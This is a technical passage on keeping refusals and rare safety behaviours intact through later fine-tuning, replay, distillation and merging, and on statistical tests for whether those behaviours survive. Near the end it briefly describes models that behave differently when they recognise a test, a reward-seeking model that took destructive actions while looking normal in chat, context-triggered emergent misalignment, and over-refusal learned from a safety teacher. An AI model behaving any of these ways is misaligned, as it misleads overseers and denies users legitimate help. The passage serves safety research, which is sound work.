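A developer can distill old behaviors throughout each later stage or in a single recovery stage at the end. During a stage, the usual teacher is the model from the end of the previous stage. The developer then needs to keep only one old checkpoint, but that teacher may already have lost part of the behavior. If the margin starts at 4 and each of four later stages preserves 90% of it, the final model has a margin of about 2.6. A recovery stage can instead use the checkpoints saved right after the model learned each behavior, but the developer has to store them all.

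Qiu (2026) compared the two approaches in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*. The student was a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It learned logic, math, code, safety and instruction following in that order, each from a public expert model that other developers had trained from the same student. Each training step used 32 prompts from one domain, with four responses to each, and most stages had 21 steps on the new domain.

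Without any protection, the final model averaged 6.2 points less on 14 benchmarks than a model that learned from all five experts at once. Qiu then tried three remedies:

- Sharing seven replay steps per stage among all the earlier domains closed 3.8 points of the gap.
- Giving each earlier domain seven replay steps in every later stage closed 5.8 points.
- A recovery stage of 35 steps, seven per domain, closed 5.9 points.

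The last two figures average two training runs, and the difference between them is well within the noise.

Three of the 14 benchmarks measure safety. StrongREJECT contains plain harmful requests, WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, and the harmless part of XSTest measures over-refusal. These are the scores after the last stage, along with those of the original model and the safety expert:

| Model | Safe responses, StrongREJECT | Safe responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
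|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 12.9% | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Safety expert | 94.9% | 67.9% | 25.2% |
| No replay | 12.2% | 11.0% | 94.7% |
| Shared budget (one safety step) | 48.3% | 14.6% | 83.1% |
| Three steps per domain | 84.6% | 27.7% | 42.9% |
| Seven steps per domain | 91.1% | 42.1% | 26.8% |
| Recovery stage | 95.2% | 44.5% | 21.0% |

Without replay, the model ended up no safer than before it had any safety training. The only stage after the safety stage was 21 steps of training on instruction following. The recovery stage used the checkpoint from the end of the safety stage as its teacher for harmful requests. Since the recovered model responded safely 95.2% of the time, that checkpoint was probably about as safe. The 21 steps therefore seem to have erased nearly all the refusals.

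A single replay step restored almost half of the safe responses to plain harmful requests, but hardly any of the safe responses to jailbreaks. A developer who tested only plain requests would have overestimated the protection. Rare behaviors could easily lag behind common ones in the same way, because a few replay steps may cover the most typical requests and leave out unusual ones.

### What the safety scores add to the average

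The methods that restored the most refusals also made the model refuse about three-quarters of the harmless XSTest questions. The safety expert refused them just as often, so the student seems to have learned to over-refuse from it. A developer should measure any checkpoint's over-refusal as well as its safety before using it as a teacher.

The average score hides this problem because its safety part contains two benchmarks that reward refusing and only one that rewards answering. In the first training run, safety accounted for about half of each of the three remedies' gains in the average score. When Qiu gave refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones equal weight, the ranking reversed. The shared budget then gained 2.7 points over training without replay, compared with 1.7 for seven steps per domain and 1.1 for the recovery stage.

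That model still gave harmful responses to about half of the StrongREJECT requests, so this doesn't make the shared budget a good choice for safety. A better teacher might have avoided the tradeoff, but Qiu tested only one safety expert as the teacher.

Doubling the recovery stage to 70 steps didn't raise the two-run average, and in the first run the share of harmless questions answered fell to 13.4%. Matching the teacher's hidden states (the internal activations at each layer) as well as its token probabilities helped when replay was scarce. Under the shared budget, it raised the StrongREJECT score from 48.3% to 64.6% but lowered the share of harmless questions answered from 83.1% to 70.9%. When Qiu also matched attention patterns, with three or seven steps per domain, the average score didn't improve.

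If each stage replays a fixed number of steps for every earlier domain, a long pipeline can spend more steps on replay than on new training. With seven steps per domain, 15 stages would need 735 replay steps but only 315 steps of new training. A recovery stage would instead need 105 steps and 15 stored checkpoints. Qiu suggests dividing such a pipeline into segments and ending each with a recovery stage, so that one consolidated model can replace the older checkpoints. Nobody has tested this on a language model.

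Qiu's evidence comes from one small model and one order of domains, and safety had to survive only one later stage. The safety prompts also made up an entire domain. A behavior that accounts for 1% of that domain would average two or three of the 224 prompts in seven replay steps. This method needs minimum quotas for rare behaviors, and saved transcripts that stop shortly before an agent's decision, just as much as a replay buffer does.

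Distillation from an earlier model can sometimes restore a weakened behavior even when the prompts are unrelated to it. Qiu describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which fine-tuning on internal documents lowered a model's score for following instructions from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model on unrelated prompts raised it to 83. But almost every prompt contains an instruction, so even unrelated prompts exercise that skill, while they would rarely exercise a habit of asking before deleting a database.

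### How three developers use distillation

Large developers have adopted these stages mainly to recover general abilities. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. It went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general quality, and finally through a distillation stage. The teachers were the last checkpoints of earlier stages, and the prompts came from the teachers' reinforcement learning data.

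That choice of prompts determines which behaviors the final stage can preserve. The objectives listed for general reinforcement learning are correctness, emotional intelligence and quality on tasks such as writing and translation. Even if a teacher refused every harmful system prompt, the student could not copy those refusals in the final stage unless the teacher's reinforcement learning data included such prompts. In describing the stage, the team gives no safety scores from before or after it.

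In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put distillation in the middle of reinforcement learning for a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They used one teacher for math, one for human preferences and one for a mix of instruction following, tool use and science questions, but none specifically for safety. The math teacher was the checkpoint from the end of supervised fine-tuning, which had included about 4,000 safety examples among more than 25 million. It could therefore have been a reasonable teacher for refusals too, but they used it to score responses to math problems.

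The method recovered the targeted skills quickly. On a math competition, distillation raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. The main results table has no safety benchmark, so it doesn't show what happened to refusals. Four more stages of reinforcement learning followed, on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering, with no later distillation stage to restore anything the model forgot during them.

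Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, is the model that most directly combines safety with distillation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) explains that Reflection trained one expert for reasoning and agent tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then distilled both into a single student, comparing the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position. For each kind of task, the teacher was either the more suitable expert or a random choice between the two.

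The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures reflect the whole pipeline, so to see whether the merging preserved refusals, a developer would compare the student with the alignment expert on the same requests.

Using two teachers can weaken a safety behavior on which they disagree. When each teacher scores half of the responses, the reverse KL is lowest where the student's margin equals the average of theirs. If the alignment expert asks before a deletion 95% of the time and the agentic expert 20% of the time, their margins are about 2.9 and −1.4. The student would settle at about 0.8 and ask 69% of the time. If a whole category of tasks went to the agentic expert, the student would learn that expert's level of caution. A developer can avoid both results by sending the trigger situations to the safer teacher, even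 when they occur within an ordinary coding task.

After training on tasks that required follow-up questions, the alignment expert began asking unnecessary ones in ordinary conversation. The developers added penalties for needless questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering, which reduced the problem. They don't say whether the penalties also affected the questions the model asks before risky actions.

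### Teaching safety last

Another option is to train safety last, so that no later training overwrites it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume this order in *ACLArena*, their study of agents. Their model learned math, search, online shopping support and instruction following. Their formulation includes a final safety stage before deployment, but they measured only the abilities, not the safety stage.

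The results show why the order of training stages matters. Accuracy on a search benchmark fell from 45.2% to 14.6% after the shopping stage, then rose to 33.5% after the instruction-following stage. A later stage can evidently restore part of an earlier skill by accident, though the math score recovered much less.

Wang and colleagues also took responses written by the math checkpoint and checked whether later checkpoints still ranked the same tokens first. They almost always did where the math checkpoint had been confident, and most changes occurred at the few positions where it had been uncertain. If the same holds for safety, an agent that is barely inclined to ask before a deletion is more likely to lose that behavior than its correct behavior suggests. In that case, a distillation loss averaged over a whole transcript may also look small even when the student's top-ranked token has changed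 at the one position that matters.

Even with a final safety stage, developers still need the other methods. They may repeat earlier stages for the next release, and customers may fine-tune the model further. The safety stage could also teach only common refusals, and then a rare behavior learned in an earlier stage would need protection from the safety training itself.

### Restricting weights and gradients

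Alssum and colleagues compared several older methods for preventing forgetting, most of them developed for image classifiers. They started from the same safety-trained Llama 2 model as in their DER experiments and fine-tuned it on math, sentiment or coding data with each method. The table shows attack success for the three tasks in that order:

| Method | What it restricts | Harmless data | 10% harmful data |
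|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0%, 6.2%, 46.4% | 76.7%, 78.3%, 86.9% |
| EWC | Weights important for safety | 44.8%, 1.6%, 8.7% | Not reported |
| LwF | Hidden states on the new prompts | 2.7%, 2.1%, 4.3% | 2.7%, 2.1%, 4.3% |
| A-GEM | Direction of each step | 0.9%, 1.6%, 0.4% | 16.6%, 15.0%, 6.8% |
| SafeLoRA | Finished weight change | Not reported | 24.4%, 72.4%, 35.5% |
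| MagMax | Weights, by merging afterwards | 16.0%, 2.2%, 9.3% | Not reported |
| DER | Raw scores on stored safety examples | 0.5%, 0.7%, 0.5% | 2.3%, 5.9%, 1.7% |

Every method reduced attack success, but DER did so most consistently. Over-refusal figures cover only LwF, DER and one other method, so some of the low attack success rates for the other methods could partly reflect a general tendency to refuse.

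**Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** attaches a spring to each weight. It adds a penalty to the loss for the new task:

penalty = Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here θᵢ,safe is the weight after safety training, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ estimates how much the weight matters for the model's responses to safety examples. The penalty keeps important weights close to their values after safety training and lets the others change freely.

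EWC needs examples of a rare behavior only when it estimates how important each weight is, which helps if the developer cannot keep the data for later training. However, a behavior with 10 examples among 10,000 has little influence on the estimate. The estimate also tends to be lowest for the behaviors the model knows best. With two options, importance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives one of them. This is 0.25 at a logit margin of zero and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. If a model refuses almost every time, EWC can therefore protect the weights that produce the refusal only weakly.

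Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protected refusals poorly during math training and damaged learning on code, where the model scored 8.5%, compared with 20.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. EWC treats each weight separately, which may contribute to both problems, since small changes to several weights can matter more together than any one of them does alone.

**Learning without forgetting (LwF)** compares the new model's last hidden state, h(x), with the safety-trained model's on the customer's own prompts:

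penalty = β · average of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

This method requires no knowledge of the rare behavior, which is both its main weakness and its appeal. It keeps the model's internal state steady on math problems and relies on that steadiness extending to dangerous situations. The steadiness apparently did extend to ordinary refusals, and over-refusal after partly harmful math training was only 3.0%, compared with 14.4% for DER. But like a low KL divergence measured only on new-task prompts, closeness on math problems doesn't guarantee that the model will stay close to the earlier one under a harmful system prompt.

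The results for LwF should also be treated with caution. On all three tasks, its attack success rates were identical to the decimal for harmless data and for data that was 10% harmful, which would be an unlikely coincidence. When 20% of the math data was harmful, attack success jumped to 55.6%. On Mistral, LwF lowered math accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

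**Averaged gradient episodic memory (A-GEM)** stores some safety examples and computes their average gradient, g_safe, at each training step. If the gradient for the new task, g, points against it, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − [(g·g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] · g_safe, when g·g_safe < 0

For example, if g is (3, −1) and g_safe is (0, 2), then g′ is (3, 0). The model can still learn from the first component without increasing the safety loss. This holds only for very small steps, because curvature can raise the safety loss on longer ones.

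Averaging the gradients can hide a conflict with a rare behavior. Suppose nine of ten stored examples are ordinary refusals with a gradient of (1, 0), and the tenth is a rare behavior with a gradient of (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1). A new-task gradient of (0.2, −1) has a dot product of +0.08 with that average, so A-GEM does not change the update. But its dot product with the rare behavior's gradient is −1, so the step weakens the rare behavior. A developer could prevent this by checking the new gradient against each behavior's gradient separately, but this takes more computation.

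SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues' paper on gradient surgery, makes the same kind of projection. It gets the safety gradient from a KL loss that keeps the model close to its original responses to safety prompts, so the reference includes the original model's relative preferences as well as a fixed refusal. Those prompts are still the method's only source of information about a rare behavior.

A-GEM reduced attack success after harmless math training from 66.0% to 0.9%. This is surprising because Yi and colleagues had found that safety gradients and gradients from harmless data were slightly aligned on average, which suggests that a projection would have little to remove. Individual batches may conflict with safety even when the average doesn't, or the conflict may appear only after refusals start to weaken. Alssum and colleagues don't report how often the projection took effect, which would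 help distinguish these explanations. A-GEM did much worse than DER with partly harmful data, where conflicts should be stronger.

**SafeLoRA** waits until fine-tuning is finished. It compares an aligned checkpoint with an unaligned one, such as a chat model with its base model, and treats the difference in each layer as a map of safety:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

ΔW′ = CΔW, where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

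SafeLoRA applies a projection to ΔW, the low-rank adapter's change to a layer's weights. The projection favors the directions in which alignment training changed the weights most, and SafeLoRA uses it only in layers where ΔW differs substantially from its projected version.

SafeLoRA requires no safety examples, but it can preserve a behavior only if that behavior is part of the difference between the two checkpoints. If the developer used a later training stage to teach an agent to ask before deleting anything, neither checkpoint contains that behavior. Even if the aligned checkpoint contains it, ordinary refusals and chat style probably account for much more of the difference. In the comparison on partly harmful data, SafeLoRA left attack success at 72.4% for the sentiment task, only slightly better than the 78.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. It could do better on harmless data, where the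 updates may be less damaging.

### Merging can average away safety

Model merging combines weights after training. For each trained model t, the developer subtracts the original weights to get a task vector:

Δₜ = θₜ − θ₀

For each weight, MagMax selects the largest change among the task vectors, multiplies it by a scaling factor and adds it to the original weight. If safety training raised a weight by 0.001 and the later model's weight is 0.003 below the original, MagMax uses the decrease. The method needs no safety prompts, but it assumes that larger changes are more important.

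In the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, MagMax reduced attack success after math training to 16.0%, far above DER's 0.5%. It also lowered the coding score from 20.7% to 14.6%.

Qiu tested another merging method, TIES, which keeps the largest 20% of changes in each task vector. Where the remaining changes to a weight disagree in direction, it chooses the direction with the larger total and averages the changes that agree. Qiu merged the five experts in two ways, either adding one expert after each stage or combining them all at the end:

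| Method | Average, 14 benchmarks | Safe responses, StrongREJECT | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, seven steps per domain | 49.0 | 91.1% | 26.8% |
| TIES after each stage | 50.4 | 19.6% | 97.3% |
| TIES at the end | 52.3 | 58.6% | 86.1% |

Stagewise merging had a better average score than any of the trained models and required no training. But it responded safely to only 19.6% of plain harmful requests, not much more than the original student's 12.9%. A developer choosing by average score would have picked a model with almost none of the safety expert's refusals.

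The size of the changes may explain part of this. Relative to the original weights, the safety expert's task vector was about a third as large as the math expert's and half as large as the logic expert's. Stagewise merging also trims the combined changes each time it adds an expert, so it can discard small changes that survived the previous merge. Qiu didn't test this explanation, and size is not the only factor, since the instruction-following expert had an even smaller task vector and its skills survived well.

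If larger weight changes survive merging better, merging is especially risky for a behavior taught with only a few examples, because its weight changes may be small. Conditions in this experiment were otherwise favorable to merging, since all five experts came from the same student and differed only slightly from it. Merging takes little enough compute that a developer can try several versions, giving the safety changes more weight in some, and test each one on every behavior that must be kept.

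## Testing whether a rare behavior is still there

After replay, distillation or merging, a developer still has to check whether each behavior survived, and a handful of prompts and one overall score aren't enough to do that. Studies of better ways to check have used knowledge questions, harmful chat requests and short pieces of code. Nobody appears to have published a test that follows a truly rare safety behavior through a later training stage, so the procedure below combines standard statistics with what those studies found.

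1. Decide what counts as a failure for each behavior before running anything. For an agent that should ask before deleting, it could be any delete command issued before the user replies.
2. Write trigger situations, each with a harmless twin in which the same response would be wrong.
3. Pick the checkpoints. The comparison needs one from just after the model learned the behavior and one from after the later stage. A checkpoint that never learned the behavior is a useful check on the test itself, because it should fail. Calculating persistence as Plaut did also takes a version trained on the later stage alone.
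4. Give every checkpoint the same prompts, tools and sampling settings, and run the earlier checkpoint twice.
5. Report failures separately for each behavior, next to over-refusal on the harmless twins.
6. Repeat any comparison that shows a decline, using new situations, before acting on it.

The second run in step 4 shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of this kind, in which models had to reject flawed items. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of the 18 items in one group the first time and 8 the second, but it gave the same verdict on only 11. With no training in between, its verdict went from right to wrong on four items and from wrong to right on three.

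### Why an average hides the loss

Suppose a test covers 50 equally weighted behaviors with 20 prompts each, and the model responds correctly 98% of the time on each behavior. If a later stage lowers that rate to 40% for one behavior, the average falls by 58/50, or about 1.2 points. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so the drop could easily be noise. The damage is easy to see in the 20 prompts for that behavior, where correct responses fall from about 20 to about 8.

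Evaluators can detect a collapse that large with only about a dozen trials per checkpoint if they measure the behavior separately, but smaller declines take many more trials.

### How many trials it takes

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

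| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent shows no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is approximately 3/n. Twenty clean trials are therefore compatible with an agent that, one time in eight, deletes something without asking.

Showing that a failure rate has risen is a different problem, because both checkpoints' results are uncertain. The usual approximation for the number of trials per checkpoint is

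n ≈ 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. A rise from 1% to 5% takes about 280 trials per checkpoint, one from 1% to 10% about 100, and one from 1% to 2% about 2,300. Exact tests, which are safer when failures are this few, need somewhat more, or about 330 for the rise from 1% to 5%.

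These figures assume independent trials, and near-duplicate prompts are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and has a model paraphrase each one ten times. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and a clean result only limits the failure rate to about 5%. If the versions always succeed or fail together, the 300 prompts are worth 30.

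Paraphrases are still worth including. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The tester should count scenarios rather than paraphrases when choosing the sample size, and resample whole scenarios when calculating error margins. Sampling one prompt 300 times covers even less, because it bounds the failure rate for that prompt only.

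### Comparing results prompt by prompt

A tester can detect smaller changes by giving both checkpoints the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Suppose the earlier checkpoint fails on 60 of 200 difficult prompts and the later one fails on 76. If the tester treats these as two separate samples, the difference is inconclusive (p ≈ 0.09). But suppose 20 prompts went from right to wrong and only 4 went from wrong to right. If the later stage had made no difference, each of those 24 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0015.

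This is McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the two checkpoints disagree. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes an exact one-sided version for detecting damage to a model, which tests only whether changes for the worse outnumber changes for the better. In the example, its p-value is about 0.0008. The same 16-prompt difference would look like noise if it came from 58 changes for the worse and 42 for the better.

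Pairing helps most when prompts vary a lot in difficulty. It helps little when the earlier checkpoint almost never fails, because nearly all the changes are then from passing to failing.

Testing many behaviors also produces false positives. With 50 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a model that hasn't changed will still show about 2.5 significant differences on average, and there is a 92% chance of at least one. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/50, the next below 0.05/49, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* applies the correction to all 40 of its tests, and then separately to the 28 specified in a written plan before the main experiment.

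At the corrected threshold of 0.001, detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 610 trials per checkpoint instead of 280. In safety testing, a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed loss, so a developer may prefer to flag every decline that is significant at the 5% level and retest only those behaviors with new prompts. Few spurious declines would appear in both rounds. However, if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, both will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger.

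### Counting what went from right to wrong

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) studied these changes by comparing almost 30 models with the earlier versions those models were trained from, using 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. They argue that gains and losses shouldn't cancel out in an average, because learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. The same applies to safety behaviors, because refusing a few more jailbreaks doesn't make up for an agent no longer asking before it deletes something.

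Their measure of forgetting is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before a stage and incorrectly after it. They report the opposite change separately. Because a lucky guess can turn into a wrong answer without any loss of knowledge, they subtract the share expected from guessing:

F_chance = [(1 − a_before) / (k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 12% of answers going from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. A model that guesses among four options is wrong three times for every time it is right, so an initial error rate of 20% implies lucky guesses on about 6.7% of questions. Multiplying that by the later error rate of 30% gives 2%, the share of answers expected to go from right to wrong by chance. Subtracting this from the 12% leaves 10% as real forgetting.

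Most training stages caused low to moderate forgetting, and larger models generally forgot less. Instruction tuning hurt performance most on questions about culture and general knowledge, but it improved math. Training on a small set of reasoning examples caused little forgetting or improvement. Results with large reasoning datasets varied widely, and no single factor explained the variation. Merging a model with its earlier version did not reliably help.

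The study also has a category for safety and truthfulness. These are the shares of questions that changed, corrected for guessing:

| Model | Later training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (32B) | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| s1.1 (7B) | Small set of reasoning examples | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| OpenThinker3 (7B) | Large reasoning dataset | 8.7% | 7.5% |
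| Nemotron Code Reasoning (7B) | Code reasoning | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| OpenMath2 (8B) | Math | 19.5% | 4.0% |

OpenThinker3's accuracy fell by about a point, although its answers went from right to wrong on nearly 9% of the questions. Accuracy rose by about 2 points for s1.1, even though its safe responses to harmful requests had fallen by more than half in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. The benchmark category consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as moral disputes, business ethics and common misconceptions, and a model can answer those well without refusing anything. Counting changes item by item finds losses that don't show up in an average, but only in behaviors that the items test.

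Some of the measured forgetting was a change in answer format. Several models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs or answered with a number where the test expected a letter. A tester should therefore read the transcripts for items whose scores went from right to wrong, since an agent that asks for permission in an unexpected format still has the behavior. The correction for guessing doesn't apply to open-ended behavior, where the repeated run of the earlier checkpoint is a better baseline.

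### Estimating failures too rare to count

If a model fails on average once in 100,000 trials, it takes about a million trials to observe ten failures. Searching for prompts that make the model fail can't replace those trials because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure doesn't show how probable it is.

One alternative is to measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. A model that responds safely to a prompt once may still have a small chance of responding harmfully to it. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when giving their most likely responses. Over 10,000 sampled responses per request, Llama complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests and Qwen with 63.9%.

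Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line predicts the highest scores in a larger set of prompts. In practice, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to 3.1 and then 2.0, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should cause a failure about 13% of the time. Comparing the forecasts for two checkpoints can reveal a decline even when neither has failed yet.

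For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also tested how system prompts affected a model's choices on questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. There, the forecast probabilities were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 in the harder cases where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

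The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict how likely a model was to start its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also show mathematically that it can be far too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. The prompts that trigger a rare safety behavior are this kind of input, so a forecast from ordinary chat is little use for predicting how a model will respond to harmful system prompts. A developer needs a separate set of prompts and a separate forecast for each trigger situation.

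Schwarzer and Niekum suggest fine-tuning the model until its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. But the fine-tuning changes the model, so it doesn't help in comparing two finished checkpoints.

For a single prompt, a tester can make failures common and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues push the model's internal activations toward harmful responses, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by

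probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version writes a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the real model writes it 0.01% of the time, each occurrence counts as 0.001. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the answer should appear about 50 times, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. The method matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

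A newer method estimates the rates for two checkpoints at once. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, exaggerate the difference between a safer checkpoint, N, and a less safe one, M:

log p_α = log p_M + α(log p_M − log p_N) − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives N, setting it to 0 gives M, and higher values give mixtures less safe than either. In the main example, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand samples from either checkpoint typically contained no failures. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

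The token probabilities of those failures also show how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α. Calling that slope s, the estimate for either checkpoint is

P(β) = P(4.5) · exp[(β − 4.5)s]

where β is 0 for M and −1 for N. With the measured rate of 12.1% and an invented slope of 1.5, the estimates would be 0.014% for M and 0.003% for N.

Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. The worst was about eight times too low. When Reichherzer and colleagues reweighted the same samples instead, one estimate was about 75 times too low, because the exaggerated model never produced the kind of failure the real model did.

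To test for a lost behavior, a developer could use the earlier checkpoint as N and the later one as M. The published evidence covers only one 8-billion-parameter model writing short code in response to fixed prompts. After a long stage of math training, most of the difference between the checkpoints may be unrelated to safety, so exaggerating it might produce strange mathematics instead of more safety failures.

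In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a similar mixture of a model and a less safe variant. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort toward unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in failure. This method could suit agents, whose mistakes often come at the end of long transcripts.

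### Generating trigger situations

All these methods need prompts that contain the trigger situation, and writing hundreds by hand is slow. Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 requests for each dangerous substance. For the questions about power and shutdown, they generated 100,000 system prompts that gave an assistant different fields of work and personalities.

A developer can test for a rare behavior by systematically varying the situations that call for it. To test whether an agent asks before deleting data, for example, the developer could combine five kinds of data, four ways the agent comes across the data, three levels of evidence that the data matter, and five deletion tools. That makes 300 combinations. If the agent passes all of them and the results are roughly independent, its failure rate in such situations is probably below about 1%. A model can write a situation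 for each combination, along with a second version in which one changed fact makes the deletion harmless, such as the agent having created the file itself.

Generated situations need checking because some won't call for the behavior, and counting those as failures would make a sound model look damaged. Checking the judge that scores the responses is just as important, since a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will make a model that never fails appear to have a 1% failure rate. When failures are rare, a person can read every flagged transcript and a random sample of the ones that passed.

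The choice of generator also affects what the test finds. Jones and colleagues used small samples to forecast whether a cheap model or a more capable, expensive one would find worse prompts for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% when the two differed by a factor of more than 100.

### When a good result is misleading

A model can describe a rule correctly after it has stopped following it. The dispatcher models, for example, kept endorsing the charter while choosing the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues cite a similar finding by other researchers that a model trained to seek reward took destructive actions but looked the same as a normal model in chat tests. The remedy is to score the model's actions by giving the agent working tools and a disposable copy of the database, then checking whether it asks before deleting. Such tests take more work than asking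 questions, so they usually cover fewer situations, and a simulated database may lack the clutter that makes the right choice hard to see in practice.

A model may also behave well only in ordinary contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of harmless chat and code with hidden security flaws. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the coding data, the rate rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that prompt was still 22.3%.

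Training on harmless data afterwards helped more but did not eliminate the misbehavior. After 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, GPT-4o almost never misbehaved on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, it misbehaved 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. At that rate, a test of 300 trials would find no misbehavior about 29% of the time.

In these experiments, later training hid a bad behavior, while a developer looking for a lost safety behavior has the reverse problem. But replaying refusals only in chat could leave a similar gap, with the model refusing in conversation but complying during a coding task. A developer can close this gap by repeating each trigger situation in the formats and subjects of every later training stage, including its system prompts, templates and tools.

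No list of contexts will be complete, because the cues that matter can be hard to guess. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it an unwanted persona, with a system prompt telling it to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. The persona mostly disappeared without a system prompt, but it came back in some versions of the model when the system prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

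A model may also behave well because it recognizes the test. Placeholder company names or a folder with one suspiciously important file can reveal that a scenario is a test. A model's behavior can change a great deal when it believes it is being tested, as Anthropic's replays of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents showed.

To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a tester can adapt situations from real transcripts and run each in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. McNemar's test then shows whether the signs change the model's behavior. Sorting the runs by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test gives weaker evidence, because the situations that look artificial may also be the easy ones. Neither method is conclusive, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the comparison will show no difference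 if both versions look artificial to the model. Measurements of the model's internal state might reveal that it recognizes a test, but developers also need to watch for failures in real use.

Finally, a test may resemble the replayed examples so closely that it measures only whether the model learned those examples. Anthropic's blackmail test had a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer should divide the scenarios between replay and testing before generating any paraphrases, so that versions of the same scenario don't appear in both. It also helps to keep one type of situation out of training entirely for each behavior. If replay covers databases and files, the test could include canceling a cloud server. A model that asks first 98% of the time with databases but only 60% of the time with servers has learned a narrower behavior than the developer intended.

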